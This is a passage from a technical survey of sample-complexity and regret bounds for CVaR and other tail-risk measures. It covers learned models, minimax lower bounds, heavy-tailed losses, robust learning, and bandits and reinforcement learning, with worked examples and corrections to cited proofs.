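For learned models, Leqi and colleagues measure the size of a class by its permutation complexity, the number of different orderings needed to sort the sample by loss for every model. This is at most the number of models, and it can be smaller because models that rank the cases alike share an ordering. For N models, with probability at least 1 − δ, their bound is

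ε = 2√(ln(4N)/(2n)) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With 1,000 models, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.053, and the margin for CVaR at α = 0.01 is 5.3. That is about half the margin of Lee and colleagues, but still vacuous. Applying the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality to each model, with δ split among them, gives an ε of only 0.023.

One step in their proof uses a constant that is too small. For a single model and a single observation, the Rademacher average in that step equals 1, but their upper bound on it is √(ln(4)/2) ≈ 0.83. A larger constant repairs the step. For finite classes, the final bound holds even with the original constant, because it is looser than the bound from the DKW inequality.

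Leqi and colleagues illustrate their theory by comparing five image classifiers on 50,000 validation images under several risks at once. Their theorem doesn't cover this comparison, because it requires bounded losses and the cross-entropy loss they use has no upper limit. Their tail figures also appear to be mislabelled. They describe one row as the mean of the worst 5% of losses, but each number in it is the model's overall mean divided by 0.95, which is what averaging the worst 95% would give if the best 5% were close to zero.

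### Losses with no upper limit

Holland and Haress were looking for guarantees for an explicit learning algorithm when losses are unbounded and only their second moment is finite. They assume that the loss is convex in the model's parameters and that the weight function is Lipschitz. At each step, the algorithm:

1. shifts the parameters slightly in a random direction,
2. estimates the loss distribution from M fresh observations,
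3. draws one more observation and weights its loss by its estimated rank,
4. uses the result to estimate the slope of the risk in that direction, and updates the parameters.

With M = √n observations per distribution estimate and about √n steps, the expected excess spectral risk is of order n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data. Tuning M can improve only the constants, although Holland and Haress suggest it as a way to improve the rate. The error from the limited number of steps is of order √(M/n) and the error from the distribution estimates is of order 1/√M, and these already balance at M = √n.

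To get a high-probability guarantee, they run the algorithm several times on separate data and choose among the results using an outlier-resistant estimate on held-out data. The error bound for that estimate depends on the slope of the weight function. For the extremile with r = 100, a second moment of 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 held-out observations, the bound is 213, of which 207 comes from the slope.

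CVaR is excluded because its weight jumps. Holland and Haress don't see this as a loss, since faster algorithms with an error of order 1/√n already exist for CVaR. The slow rate isn't inherent to the spectral problem, because the certificate for the plain empirical CVaR of heavy-tailed losses controls all thresholds at once and so extends to spectral risks, with the largest weight in place of 1/α.

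Mehta and colleagues prove a simple bound for one fixed model that needs no limit on the slope. If E|L|ᵖ is finite for some p > 2, the root-mean-square error of the empirical spectral risk is at most

2 · s(1) · (p/(p − 2)) · (E|L|ᵖ)^(1/p) / √n.

This bound applies to both CVaR and the extremile. With a fourth moment of 1 and a largest weight of 100, it is 4 for 10,000 observations and 0.4 for a million. It bounds a typical error, so a 95% certificate obtained from it with Chebyshev's inequality would have a margin about 4.5 times as large.

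### Training on small batches minimizes a different risk

Neural networks train on small random batches, and the average of many batch losses is an unbiased estimate of the mean loss over the full sample. But when losses are weighted by rank, the batch average is generally biased, because a loss that ranks first in a batch may rank much lower in the full sample.

At α = 0.01, the empirical CVaR of a batch of 100 is its largest loss. Averaged over many batches, this gives the expected worst loss in 100 outputs. In the running example, that is 0.20, while the true CVaR is 0.28. Training this way in effect minimizes the extremile with r = 100. Batches of 1,000 give about 0.26, and batches of one give the ordinary mean, 0.0028.

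A certificate needs the empirical risk of the full sample. The average of the batch risks is too low, so using it in the bound would make the certificate invalid. Recomputing the risk on the full sample once after training solves this.

Second, the trained model may not minimize the full-sample risk, as bounds on the excess risk require. For convex losses with a limited slope, Mehta and colleagues bound how far batch training can fall short of that minimum. The bound contains a bias term that more training steps can't reduce:

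2 · C · B · (1 − m/n),

where m is the batch size, B is the range of the losses and C is the largest difference between the weight function and 1. For CVaR at α = 0.01, with batches of 100 from 10,000 observations and losses between 0 and 1, this term is 196. The actual bias in the example is 0.08, so the bound is very pessimistic, but nothing in it rules out a poor result.

Their own algorithm ranks the whole sample and updates the ranking periodically. For convex losses with a regularization term, it converges to the minimum of the regularized full-sample risk. The generalization bounds can then be applied to the solution it finds.

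### Weights that grow without limit

Some weight functions are unbounded, such as s(u) = 1/(2√(1 − u)), for which g(p) = √p. Bounds that depend on s(1) are then useless, but a guarantee may still exist. Whether one does depends on how much total weight falls on the events that a sample is likely to miss.

In the running example, the square-root risk is 0.2 × √0.01 + 0.8 × √0.001 = 0.045. The two binomial bounds used for the table certify that it is at most 0.056. This bound is informative because the extreme weights apply to so little of the distribution that the worst one in a million outputs gets only 0.1% of the total weight.

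A steeper weight, such as g(p) = p^0.1, changes this. An event of probability 1/10,000 and loss 1 then contributes 0.4 to the risk, and a test of 10,000 outputs misses it 37% of the time. For g(p) = p^c, the part of the risk that a sample can miss is of order n^(−c), which shrinks more slowly than 1/√n when c is below one half. As c goes to zero, the risk approaches the largest possible loss, which no sample can bound.

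Unbounded losses make the problem worse, because the square-root risk can be infinite even when the loss has finite variance. If the weight is bounded, any non-negative loss with a finite mean has finite risk.

### Weights that fall before they rise

Cumulative prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes, including their tendency to give too much weight to both extremes. Khim and colleagues include risks based on it, as do Leqi and colleagues. In one version from the experiments of Khim and colleagues, the weight is 1.7 for the best outcomes, falls to 0.4 at the 43rd percentile and rises to 2.6 at the worst case. This risk puts less emphasis on the tail than CVaR at α = 0.3, and it equals 0.007 in the running example.

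Such a risk is no longer subadditive. Suppose each of two components fails on 80% of runs, at least one of them fails on every run, and each failure has a loss of 1. Both then fail on 60% of runs. Each component has a risk of 0.76, but the pipeline has a risk of 1.65, which is more than the components' total of 1.53. The violation comes from the falling part of the weight function. It can't occur here if failures are rare enough that both components together fail on fewer than half of the runs, because only the rising part then affects the comparison.

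Losing convexity is more serious for training. A weighted sum of sorted convex losses is convex if the weights never decrease. Other weights may create local minima, and Leqi and colleagues prove only that their training method approaches a point where the gradient is small. The generalization bound still holds, so the developer can certify the risk of the trained model.

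## Proofs of impossibility: how many samples any method needs

The bounds so far give a sample size that is enough for a particular method. If that size is a billion observations, the problem may be hard or the proof may be crude. A minimax lower bound can distinguish these cases because it applies to every method, including those not yet invented. It says that for any rule that turns n observations into an estimate or a model, a given class contains some distribution on which the rule's error is at least a certain amount. That distribution may depend on the rule, so the bound doesn't imply that every distribution is hard. For example, a rule that always answers 0.3 is exactly right whenever CVaR is 0.3.

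### The two-point proof

The simplest lower bounds use only two distributions. Their CVaRs differ, but their samples look so similar that no method can reliably estimate both CVaRs.

Consider two systems with yes/no losses and failure rates

p₀ = α(1/2 − ε) and p₁ = α(1/2 + ε).

Both rates are below α, so CVaR is p/α, which is 1/2 − ε for the first system and 1/2 + ε for the second. Suppose that, for any distribution, a developer's rule estimates CVaR with error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The developer can then identify the system by choosing the second if the estimate is above 1/2 and the first otherwise. For either system, this choice is wrong with probability at most δ.

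By a standard inequality due to Bretagnolle and Huber, the two error probabilities of any such test add up to at least ½e^(−nD), where D is the KL divergence between single outputs of the two systems. For small α, D is about p₀ ln(p₀/p₁) + p₁ − p₀, which is at most 4αε². The error probabilities add up to at most 2δ, so

n ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / (4αε²).

The failure rates differ by 2αε, while the standard error of a measured failure rate is about √(α/(2n)). To distinguish the rates, n must therefore be at least of order 1/(αε²).

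The constant in this inequality is too small. With yes/no losses, the best test counts failures and compares the count with a cut-off, so we can calculate the required sample size almost exactly. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expected counts in the two cases are 0.4αn and 0.6αn. By the normal approximation, the test can distinguish the cases reliably enough once αn reaches about 134, whereas the inequality only requires 40.

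*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) uses a pair of this kind to show that every estimator has an expected error of at least order 1/√(αn) on some loss between 0 and 1. Empirical CVaR attains this rate, so another estimator could improve only the constant. When n is below about 1/α, comparing failure rates of α/2 and α shows that the error doesn't shrink as n grows.

VaR is 0 for all these systems, so a developer who already knew it would need just as much data. The difficulty therefore comes from estimating the tail's average rather than from finding where the tail starts.

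### When the test finds no failures

A system with a CVaR near 1/2 is a hard case. A developer with a much safer system may only want to show that its CVaR is at most ε, which means a failure rate of at most αε. By the zero-failure rule, this takes about ln(1/δ)/(αε) tests without a failure.

No method can do much better. A system that never fails always produces a sample with no failures, but a system whose failure rate is just above αε also does so with probability of about e^(−αεn). A rule that certifies every system with a failure-free sample will then wrongly certify the second system. Keeping that probability below δ takes the same number of tests, about 3/(αε) at δ = 0.05. A rule that certified only half of all failure-free samples, chosen at random, would still need about 2.3/(αε).

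The table gives the number of tests at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For comparison, the last column gives the number of observations at which the DKW bound's margin Δ/α falls to 0.1.

| α | Clean tests to show CVaR ≤ 0.1 (30/α) | Minimum to estimate CVaR within 0.1 (134/α) | DKW bound (150/α²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,000 | 13,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.0001 | 300,000 | 1.3 million | 15 billion |
| 0.000001 | 30 million | 130 million | 150 trillion |

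No method can succeed with the sample sizes in the first two columns of counts, because samples that small don't contain the answer. The last column instead reflects a limit of the method used. For yes/no losses, dividing the measured failure rate by α gives an estimate within 0.1 after at most about 384/α observations, roughly three times the minimum. At α = 0.0001, that is 3.8 million observations instead of 15 billion.

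### Ordinary learning inside CVaR learning

Choosing a model is harder than measuring one. Mansouri derives lower bounds for it by hiding an ordinary learning problem inside a CVaR problem.

Take any problem where the aim is a low mean loss and losses lie between 0 and 1. Build a new problem in which each case is, with probability α, a case from the original problem and otherwise a blank on which every model has a loss of 0. Each model's CVaR at level α in the new problem equals its mean loss in the original one. To see this, let a be the loss on an original case. The expression in the minimization formula is then

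θ + E[(a − θ)₊] = E[max(a, θ)] for θ ≥ 0,

which is smallest at θ = 0, where it equals E[a].

Now suppose someone has a good CVaR learner that uses n observations. We can turn it into an ordinary learner that uses about 4αn:

1. Make n slots and mark each one as active with probability α.
2. Put the ordinary observations into the active slots and blanks into the others.
3. Run the CVaR learner on the result and keep the model it returns.

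The model's excess CVaR equals its excess mean loss in the original problem. The construction fails only if more than 4αn slots become active, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with αn. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.01, the CVaR learner receives about 100 real observations and 9,900 blanks.

CVaR learning from n observations is therefore at least as hard as ordinary learning from about 4αn. For the hardest classes of N models, ordinary learning from m observations has an excess of order √(log N/m), so CVaR learning has an excess of at least order

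√(log N/(αn)).

This lower bound matches the upper bound for finite classes. For the same accuracy, choosing among 1,000 models instead of 10 takes about three times as much data, while targeting the worst 0.01% of cases instead of the worst 1% takes a hundred times as much. If the learner must also satisfy differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the result, the excess gains a term of order log N/(αnε), where a smaller ε means stricter privacy.

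For losses that are convex in a model's parameters, and leaving out the privacy term, Mansouri's lower bound is of order 1/√(αn) and the upper bound is of order 1/(α√n), which is larger by a factor of 1/√α. This extra factor may come from the proof of the upper bound, which treats the threshold θ as one more parameter and applies a general theorem about convex learning. Mansouri suggests that arguments specific to CVaR could improve the upper bound.

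### Heavy-tailed losses

When losses have no upper limit, the required sample grows faster as α shrinks. Suppose that only the mean of L^(1+λ) is limited, to at most M. A loss may then equal b = (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)) with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. A sample of size n misses the large value about 37% of the time and then looks exactly like a sample from a loss that is always 0. But the two CVaRs differ by

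b/(αn) = (1/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · n^(−λ/(1+λ)),

as long as 1/n is at most α. Whatever a rule reports after an all-zero sample, it is off by at least half this amount for one of the two losses.

Mulumudi and colleagues extend this idea to the choice among N models. They construct N distributions, each with a different best model. Nearly every observation is harmless, but with a small probability p it lands in one of several cells, where each model has either a large loss or none. The distributions differ only in making some cells slightly more likely than others. If p is of order log N/n, the sample contains only about log N informative observations, which are too few to identify the distribution. Every learner then has an expected excess CVaR of at least order

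(1/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · (log N/n)^(λ/(1+λ))

on one of them. Their proof uses too few cells to make the N distributions as different as it requires. Adding cells repairs it without changing the bound.

Solving for n shows that an excess of ε takes a sample of order

log N · M^(1/λ) / (αε)^((1+λ)/λ).

With M fixed, dividing α by 10 multiplies the required number of samples by 100 if the variance is finite (λ = 1), and by 1,000 if λ = 1/2. For losses between 0 and 1, the factor is 10.

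Mulumudi and colleagues call their upper bound minimax optimal, which refers to its rate, not its constants. For 1,000 models with α = 0.01, M = 1 and λ = 1/2, their lower bound shows that any method needs at least about 79,000 observations to achieve an expected excess of 0.1. Their upper bound for finite classes requires about 720 billion observations to guarantee the same excess with 95% confidence. The true requirement could lie anywhere between these two figures, which differ by a factor of about nine million.

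They also claim that dependent data unavoidably reduce the effective sample size from n to n/log n. Their proof reuses the blocks from their upper bound and again counts each block as one observation. Discarding data is valid in an upper bound, but a lower bound must also hold for learners that use every observation in a block. The logarithm may therefore come from their proof technique rather than from the dependence itself. Their lower bound for independent data still applies, since independent data are a special case of the dependent setting.

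### Robust learning when the adversary has a budget

In the dual form of CVaR, an adversary reweights cases, and changing the limits on the adversary gives other robust risks. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, determine how many samples some of these risks require when losses are binary.

CVaR allows any weights w with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1. A Cressie-Read divergence of order k > 1 and radius ρ limits a moment of w and not its maximum:

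E[wᵏ] ≤ 1 + k(k − 1)ρ.

Since w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1 imply E[wᵏ] ≤ α^(−(k−1)), a Cressie-Read adversary can use every reweighting that CVaR allows if

1 + k(k − 1)ρ ≥ α^(−(k−1)).

The robust risk is then at least as large as CVaR. The converse fails for every finite k because, with any positive radius, the adversary can exceed any fixed cap on w on sufficiently rare events. The two constraints coincide only as k goes to infinity, with ρ chosen to make the last condition an equality.

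At α = 0.01 and k = 2, equality gives ρ = 49.5. A system with failure rate p below 0.01 then has a robust risk of p + √(99p(1 − p)). At p = 0.001, the robust risk is 0.32 and the CVaR is 0.1. At p = 0.000001, the robust risk is 0.01, a hundred times the CVaR.

For yes/no losses, both risks depend only on the failure rate and never fall as it rises. The model with the fewest failures in the sample therefore minimizes both empirical risks, and ordinary training already finds it. What changes is how precisely the learner must know the failure rate. Let d be the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the class. If some model in the class never fails, Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that a robust excess of ε takes a sample of order

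max{ 1/ε, ρ^(1/(k−1)) / ε^(k/(k−1)) } · (d + log(1/δ)).

Without a perfect model, the order is

max{ 1/ε², ρ^(1/(k−1)) / ε^(max(2, k/(k−1))) } · (d + log(1/δ)),

up to logarithmic factors. Each result combines an upper bound with a lower bound for every method.

In the example with k = 2, a robust risk of at most 0.1 requires a failure rate of about 0.0001 or less. Confirming this for one fixed system takes 30,000 tests without a failure, compared with 3,000 for the same limit on CVaR.

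With ρ tied to α as above, ρ^(1/(k−1)) approaches 1/α as k grows, and the two orders become (d + log(1/δ))/(αε) and (d + log(1/δ))/(αε²). These agree with the requirements for CVaR on a single model. The constants in the theorems depend on k, so taking this limit doesn't prove a result for CVaR. But when the class contains a perfect model, the CVaR result follows directly from classical theory, because a CVaR of at most ε is the same as a failure rate of at most αε.

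The case k = 2 also shows that when upper and lower bounds differ, either one can be loose. Zhou and Liu (2023) had earlier proved that, without a perfect model, order d/ε⁴ observations are enough and order d/ε² are necessary. With a perfect model, their upper and lower bounds were of order d/ε² and d/ε. The correct order is d/ε² in both cases, so their upper bound was too high without a perfect model and their lower bound was too low with one.

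As k approaches 1, the Cressie-Read divergence becomes the KL divergence, and rare events can dominate the risk. An adversary with a KL budget of 1 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million failure to 9.5%, and of a one-in-a-trillion failure to 4.3%. CVaR at α = 0.01 multiplies either probability by at most 100. Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave the sample size for the KL case open, but suspect it grows faster than any power of 1/ε.

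### Unlucky samples are not the same as bad outputs

The term "quantile risk" can refer to a tail over training samples instead of the tail of the loss. El Hanchi, Maddison and Erdogdu (2024), in *Minimax Linear Regression under the Quantile Risk*, measure a fitted model by its excess mean error and study how large that excess is for all but a fraction δ of training samples. Their quantile is set by δ, the chance of an unlucky sample, and not by α. A method can therefore have a low quantile risk and still produce models that make huge errors on rare inputs. Mulumudi and colleagues cite this work among guarantees for quantile-based risks that mostly assume light tails. However, it does not bound a tail of the loss, and some of its results allow heavy-tailed noise.

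For linear regression with d input variables and Gaussian noise of variance σ², El Hanchi and colleagues calculate the lowest quantile risk any method can guarantee and show that ordinary least squares attains it. With squared error and enough data, it is of order

σ²(d + log(1/δ))/n.

A more elaborate method reaches the same order when the noise has only a limited variance, provided the inputs have finite fourth moments. With d = 100, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases d + ln(1/δ) only from 103 to 107. By contrast, the excess of plain empirical CVaR minimization under heavy tails can grow as a power of 1/δ. El Hanchi and colleagues trace their question to Catoni's similar finding in 2012 that the sample mean is no longer the best estimator at high confidence when only the variance is finite. For means and regression, the poor dependence on δ therefore comes from the choice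 of estimator, and better estimators avoid it.

Their exact result also shows which confidence levels no method can reach. Suppose one input variable is nonzero in only one case in 10,000. A training sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such case, and it then gives no information about the variable's coefficient, which could be any number. The best possible quantile risk is therefore infinite at any confidence level of 63.3% or more.

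### Events much rarer than 1/n

Suppose 10,000 tests show no severe failure. A system that never fails always gives this result, one that fails once in a billion outputs gives it 99.999% of the time, and one that fails once in a million gives it 99.0% of the time. Someone who considered the three equally likely before the tests should afterwards assign them probabilities of 33.4%, 33.4% and 33.1%.

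At α = 0.000001, the system that never fails has a CVaR of 0 and the one that fails once in a million outputs has a CVaR of 1, which is the largest possible difference. Any CVaR estimate a developer reports after a test with no failures is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for one of these two systems.

The same holds when the sample contains some large losses. Suppose we move a probability of 1/(10n) in any loss distribution to a loss of any size. About 90% of samples of size n contain no losses from the moved probability, so the change can't be detected from them. If losses can't exceed 1, the move changes CVaR by at most 1/(10αn), which is 0.001 for n = 10,000 and α = 0.01. If losses are unbounded, the change can be arbitrarily large, as shown earlier.

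A developer might fit a smooth curve to the largest observed losses and extend it to rarer events. They can test the curve only within the range of the observed losses, so extending it further requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

These lower bounds apply when developers learn about a system only from independent draws of its ordinary outputs. They do not cover evidence from searching for inputs that cause failures or from examining the model's internal computations.

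## Proofs for sequential decisions: CVaR in bandits and reinforcement learning

In all the problems so far, the loss distribution stayed fixed while the data came in. When a system acts repeatedly, its choices determine what it observes. It can learn about the tail of an action's loss distribution only by taking that action, which may cause the losses it should avoid.

The simplest sequential decision problem is the multi-armed bandit. In each of K rounds, a learner picks one of A actions, called arms, and observes a loss drawn from that action's distribution. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states. An episode has H steps, and at each step the learner sees which of S states it is in, picks an action, incurs a loss and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking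 actions, and reinforcement learning is the search for a good policy when the transition probabilities are unknown.

Regret is the CVaR of the learner's policy minus the CVaR of the best policy, summed over all K rounds or episodes. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average gap between the two CVaRs goes to zero.

Papers in this area usually maximize rewards. If the total reward is between 0 and 1, subtracting it from 1 gives a loss with the same regret, so their results apply directly to losses.

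### Static and iterated CVaR

CVaR has two natural versions for an episode with several steps. Static CVaR is the CVaR of the episode's total loss. Iterated CVaR applies the measure at every step, working backwards from the end. The value of a state is the loss incurred there plus the CVaR of the next state's value, taken over the possible next states.

The two can rank policies differently. Suppose α = 0.1 and the first step leads to a fragile state with probability 0.1; otherwise, the episode ends without loss. In the fragile state, the system can either continue, which causes a loss of 1 with probability 0.1 and no loss otherwise, or stop, which always causes a loss of 0.3.

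| Plan for the fragile state | Mean loss | Static CVaR | Iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Stop | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the system continues, 1% of episodes fail, so static CVaR is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. Iterated CVaR is 1, because failures make up the worst 10% of outcomes from the fragile state, which gives that state a value of 1, and the fragile state makes up the worst 10% of outcomes of the first step. Continuing is therefore better than stopping under static CVaR but worse under iterated CVaR.

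The example also shows that static CVaR is time-inconsistent. At the start, the best plan is to continue in the fragile state. But someone who recalculates CVaR after reaching that state gets 1 for continuing and 0.3 for stopping, and so stops. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Xu, Gao and He, 2023) gives this inconsistency as a reason for applying risk measures step by step.

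In the dual form, the static adversary can multiply the probability of any complete path by at most 1/α. The iterated adversary can multiply the probability of each transition by up to 1/α, so it can multiply the probability of a path with two random transitions by up to 1/α². In the example, this raises the probability of the failing path from 0.01 to 1.

*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) recommends iterated CVaR for tasks where a catastrophic state is unacceptable at any step, such as flying an unmanned helicopter near workers. It describes static CVaR as suitable for tasks where bad outcomes are costly but not fatal, as in finance.

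However, iterated CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR. Suppose the first step leads with probability 0.05 to a state where a loss of 1 is certain, and otherwise to a state where a loss of 1 has probability 0.05. Then 9.75% of episodes incur the loss, so static CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.975. Iterated CVaR assigns the second state a value of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so the worst 10% of first steps average (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. An upper bound on iterated CVaR therefore may not hold for the CVaR of the total loss.

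Static CVaR is also easier to certify for a fixed policy. Each test episode yields one total loss, so the bounds for fixed models apply with n equal to the number of episodes.

### Bandits

In *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023) determined how CVaR regret grows in bandits with losses between 0 and 1. Their upper-confidence-bound algorithm calculates how good each action could plausibly be and plays the one with the best plausible value. It therefore plays an action either because the action is good or because there are too few observations to rule it out, in which case playing it provides more observations.

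For an action with N observations so far, the lowest plausible CVaR is

min over θ of { θ + (sample mean of (L − θ)₊ − b)/α },

b = √(2α ln(AK/δ)/N) + ln(AK/δ)/N.

The bonus b allows for sampling error. Its main term contains √α because the excess over VaR has variance at most α. The uncertainty in CVaR is therefore of order 1/√(αN), as for a fixed model. An earlier algorithm based on the DKW inequality had regret proportional to 1/α, while another based on Brown's inequality had the better rate only for continuous losses.

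The chosen action's plausible CVaR is no higher than the best action's true CVaR, so each round costs at most the width of the uncertainty. When the learner divides its rounds evenly, each action contributes

1/√α · (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√(K/A)) ≈ 2√(K/(αA)),

and A actions contribute about 2√(AK/α). The full bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

regret ≤ 4√(AK/α) ln(AK/δ) + 16(A/α) ln²(AK/δ).

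No algorithm can improve on a regret of √(AK/α) by more than constant and logarithmic factors. By the two-point method, K/A observations are too few to distinguish failure rates near α that differ by about √(αA/K). The corresponding CVaRs differ by about √(A/(αK)), which adds up to √(AK/α) over K rounds. Wang and colleagues prove that expected regret on the hardest problem is at least √((A − 1)K/α)/65.

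They state this for K of at least √((A − 1)/(8α)), but that threshold is too low. With two actions and α = 10⁻⁸, the theorem would imply a regret of about 9,100 after 3,536 rounds, although each round can add at most 1 to the regret. Requiring K to be at least (A − 1)/(8α) removes the contradiction.

With five actions, α = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the upper bound is uninformative for about the first nine million rounds because it exceeds K, the largest possible regret.

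### Bad rounds that a regret bound allows

Wang and colleagues describe low CVaR regret as a guarantee of safe exploration, which is too strong. Regret adds up the CVaRs of the policies the learner used, and it can be small even if some of those policies were terrible. Suppose that in one round out of every 100, the learner plays an action whose loss is always 1, and in the other rounds it plays an action whose loss is always 0. Its average regret is only 0.01. But the worst 1% of the losses it incurred all equal 1, so the CVaR of those incurred losses at α = 0.01 is 1.

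Their own algorithm plays bad actions surprisingly often. Suppose one of five actions always fails and the other four never do. At α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm plays the failing action more than 7,000 times in ten million rounds, because its bonus depends on the number of plays and not on their outcomes. Three failures in three plays would already be strong evidence against the action, since an action with a failure rate below α would produce them with probability less than one in a million.

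The same problem affects the policy the learner finally deploys. Wang and colleagues suggest a uniform mixture of all the policies used during learning. If a developer draws one policy at random and keeps it, that policy's expected excess CVaR is the average regret. If the system draws a new policy for each episode, the CVaR is that of the combined losses from all the policies, which is again 1 in the example with one bad round in 100.

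### Finding the best arm

A developer who can test actions in a simulator may not care about losses during learning. The aim is then best-arm identification, which means finding the action with the lowest CVaR, with probability at least 1 − δ, from as few observations as possible.

Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja (2020), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures*, show that this is impossible if the loss distributions are unrestricted. Any method with the required reliability needs an infinite number of observations on average. Their lower bound on the expected number is

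ln(1/(4δ))/V,

where V measures how much information each observation provides, under the best division of observations among the actions, against the most similar problem with a different best action. Because a tiny probability of an enormous loss can raise CVaR almost undetectably, as shown earlier, the most similar problem can be arbitrarily close, and V is zero.

The problem becomes solvable if the mean of |L|^(1+λ) is at most M for some λ > 0. Agrawal and colleagues give an algorithm that repeatedly estimates the loss distributions, calculates which division of observations would be best if the estimates were exact, and samples accordingly. Its expected number of observations matches the lower bound, including the constant, as δ goes to zero. The same approach finds the action with the lowest VaR without a moment limit.

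As with the earlier moment conditions, the user has to supply M and can't confirm it from a sample. Agrawal and colleagues suggest estimating the moment from data and adding a generous margin, but accept that this will sometimes fail.

Under some strong assumptions about the shape of the loss distributions, a learner can find the action with the lowest CVaR by comparing means, without estimating the tail. Agrawal and colleagues show that if all the distributions belong to one standard single-parameter exponential family, such as normal distributions with the same variance, the action with the lowest mean also has the lowest CVaR.

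### Static CVaR and the remaining budget

In an MDP, the best action for minimizing static CVaR depends on the loss so far as well as the current state. This is because, for a fixed θ, the objective in the minimization formula is to find the policy with the lowest expected excess of total loss over θ. If the loss so far is 0.5 below θ, a further loss of 0.4 adds nothing to the excess, but once the loss has reached θ, any further loss adds its full amount.

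Wang and colleagues build on a result by Bäuerle and Ott, who showed that the learner needs to remember only this remaining budget, θ minus the loss so far, and not the whole history. Adding the budget to the state turns the problem into an ordinary MDP with the final excess as its cost. In each episode, their algorithm, CVaR-UCBVI:

1. estimates the transition probabilities from the transitions seen so far,
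2. works backwards from the last step to find the lowest plausible expected excess for every state and budget, subtracting a bonus for uncertainty,
3. picks the starting θ that minimizes θ plus this excess divided by α,
4. runs the resulting policy for one episode, updating the budget after each step.

The algorithm has to learn only the transition probabilities, because the theory assumes that the loss distribution for each state and action is known.

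For the lower bound, Wang and colleagues use a tree in which each sequence of actions leads to a different end state and only the last step produces a reward. This is a bandit with about SA arms, so expected regret is at least of order √(SAK/α). The number of states in such a tree grows as A^(H−1), so five actions and ten steps give about 2.4 million states.

Their upper bound on regret depends on the bonus. A simple bonus treats the uncertainty at each step separately and gives a bound of order √(SAHK)/α. A variance-based bonus removes the factor √H, because the variances at the individual steps add up to the variance of the episode's excess over θ, and that variance is at most 1 regardless of the episode's length.

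To improve 1/α to 1/√α, the proof must show that this variance is of order α. That is true when θ equals VaR, but the learner only has an estimate of VaR. Wang and colleagues therefore assumed that under every policy the total loss has a continuous distribution whose density is at least some p_min > 0, which keeps the learner's θ close to VaR. The assumption excludes yes/no losses and any others that take only a few values. It also excludes the tree problems used for the lower bound, so the matching upper and lower bounds applied to different problems. Wang and colleagues left open whether the assumption was necessary.

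### Removing the continuity assumption

*Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, preprint, August 2026) shows that it isn't. The algorithm stays the same, and the new step in the proof is short.

At θ = 1 the excess is zero, because the total loss can't exceed 1, so the expression that the algorithm minimizes equals 1. At the θ it actually chooses, the expression can't be larger:

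θ + (estimated excess)/α ≤ 1.

The estimated excess is therefore at most α(1 − θ), which is at most α. The true expected excess is larger than the estimate by no more than the estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate. Because the excess lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most its mean, and so at most α plus the estimation error. The proof does not need to show that θ is close to VaR.

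For example, let the loss be 1 with probability exactly α and 0 otherwise. Every θ from 0 to 1 minimizes the formula, so the algorithm may choose a θ far from VaR. Even at θ = 0, the variance of the excess is only α(1 − α).

The table compares the main terms of the regret bounds for S = 10, A = 5, H = 10 and α = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. Wang and colleagues cite Bastani and colleagues' result as the only earlier regret bound for this problem.

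| Bound | Condition on losses | Main term | Multiple of √(SAK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | none | √(S³AHK)/α | 3,162 |
| Wang and colleagues, simple bonus | none | √(SAHK)/α | 316 |
| Wang and colleagues, variance-based bonus | none | √(SAK)/α | 100 |
| Wang and colleagues, variance-based bonus | density at least p_min | √(SAK/α) | 10 |
| Chen | none | √(SAK/α) | 10 |

The main term describes the bound only when K is very large. Chen's full bound, with ℓ = ln(HSAK/δ), is

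25ℓ√(SAK/α) + 300ℓ²SAHK^(1/4)/α + 400ℓ³S²AH/α.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term exceeds the second when K^(1/4) is at least H√(SA/α), and it exceeds the third when √K is at least H√(S³A/α). Raising these to the fourth power and squaring them gives

K ≥ S²A²H⁴/α² and K ≥ S³AH²/α.

In the example these are 2.5 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10⁷ episodes, so the main term dominates only after about the larger number. With the constants and logarithms included, it takes about 8 × 10²² episodes at 95% confidence. The bound drops below K, and so begins to limit regret, after about 10¹⁴ episodes. Chen notes that the result doesn't establish optimality when α shrinks as K grows.

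Exact computation would have to cover every possible budget, so Wang and colleagues round rewards to multiples of a small number η. Rounding adds at most KHη/α to the regret. They set η = 1/√K and describe this addition as lower order, but it then equals H√K/α, which grows as fast in K as the main term. In the example it is 14 times √(SAK/α). A smaller η fixes this, but computing time grows as 1/η².

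### Iterated CVaR

Iterated CVaR is simpler to plan for, because the best action depends only on the current state and step. But it can be much harder to learn. Du and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed to find a policy within ε of the best is at most of order

min{ 1/p, 1/α^(H−1) } · H³S²A/(α²ε²),

ignoring logarithms. Here p is the smallest nonzero probability with which any policy reaches any state at a given step. Each step contributes a loss of up to 1, so the total can be as large as H.

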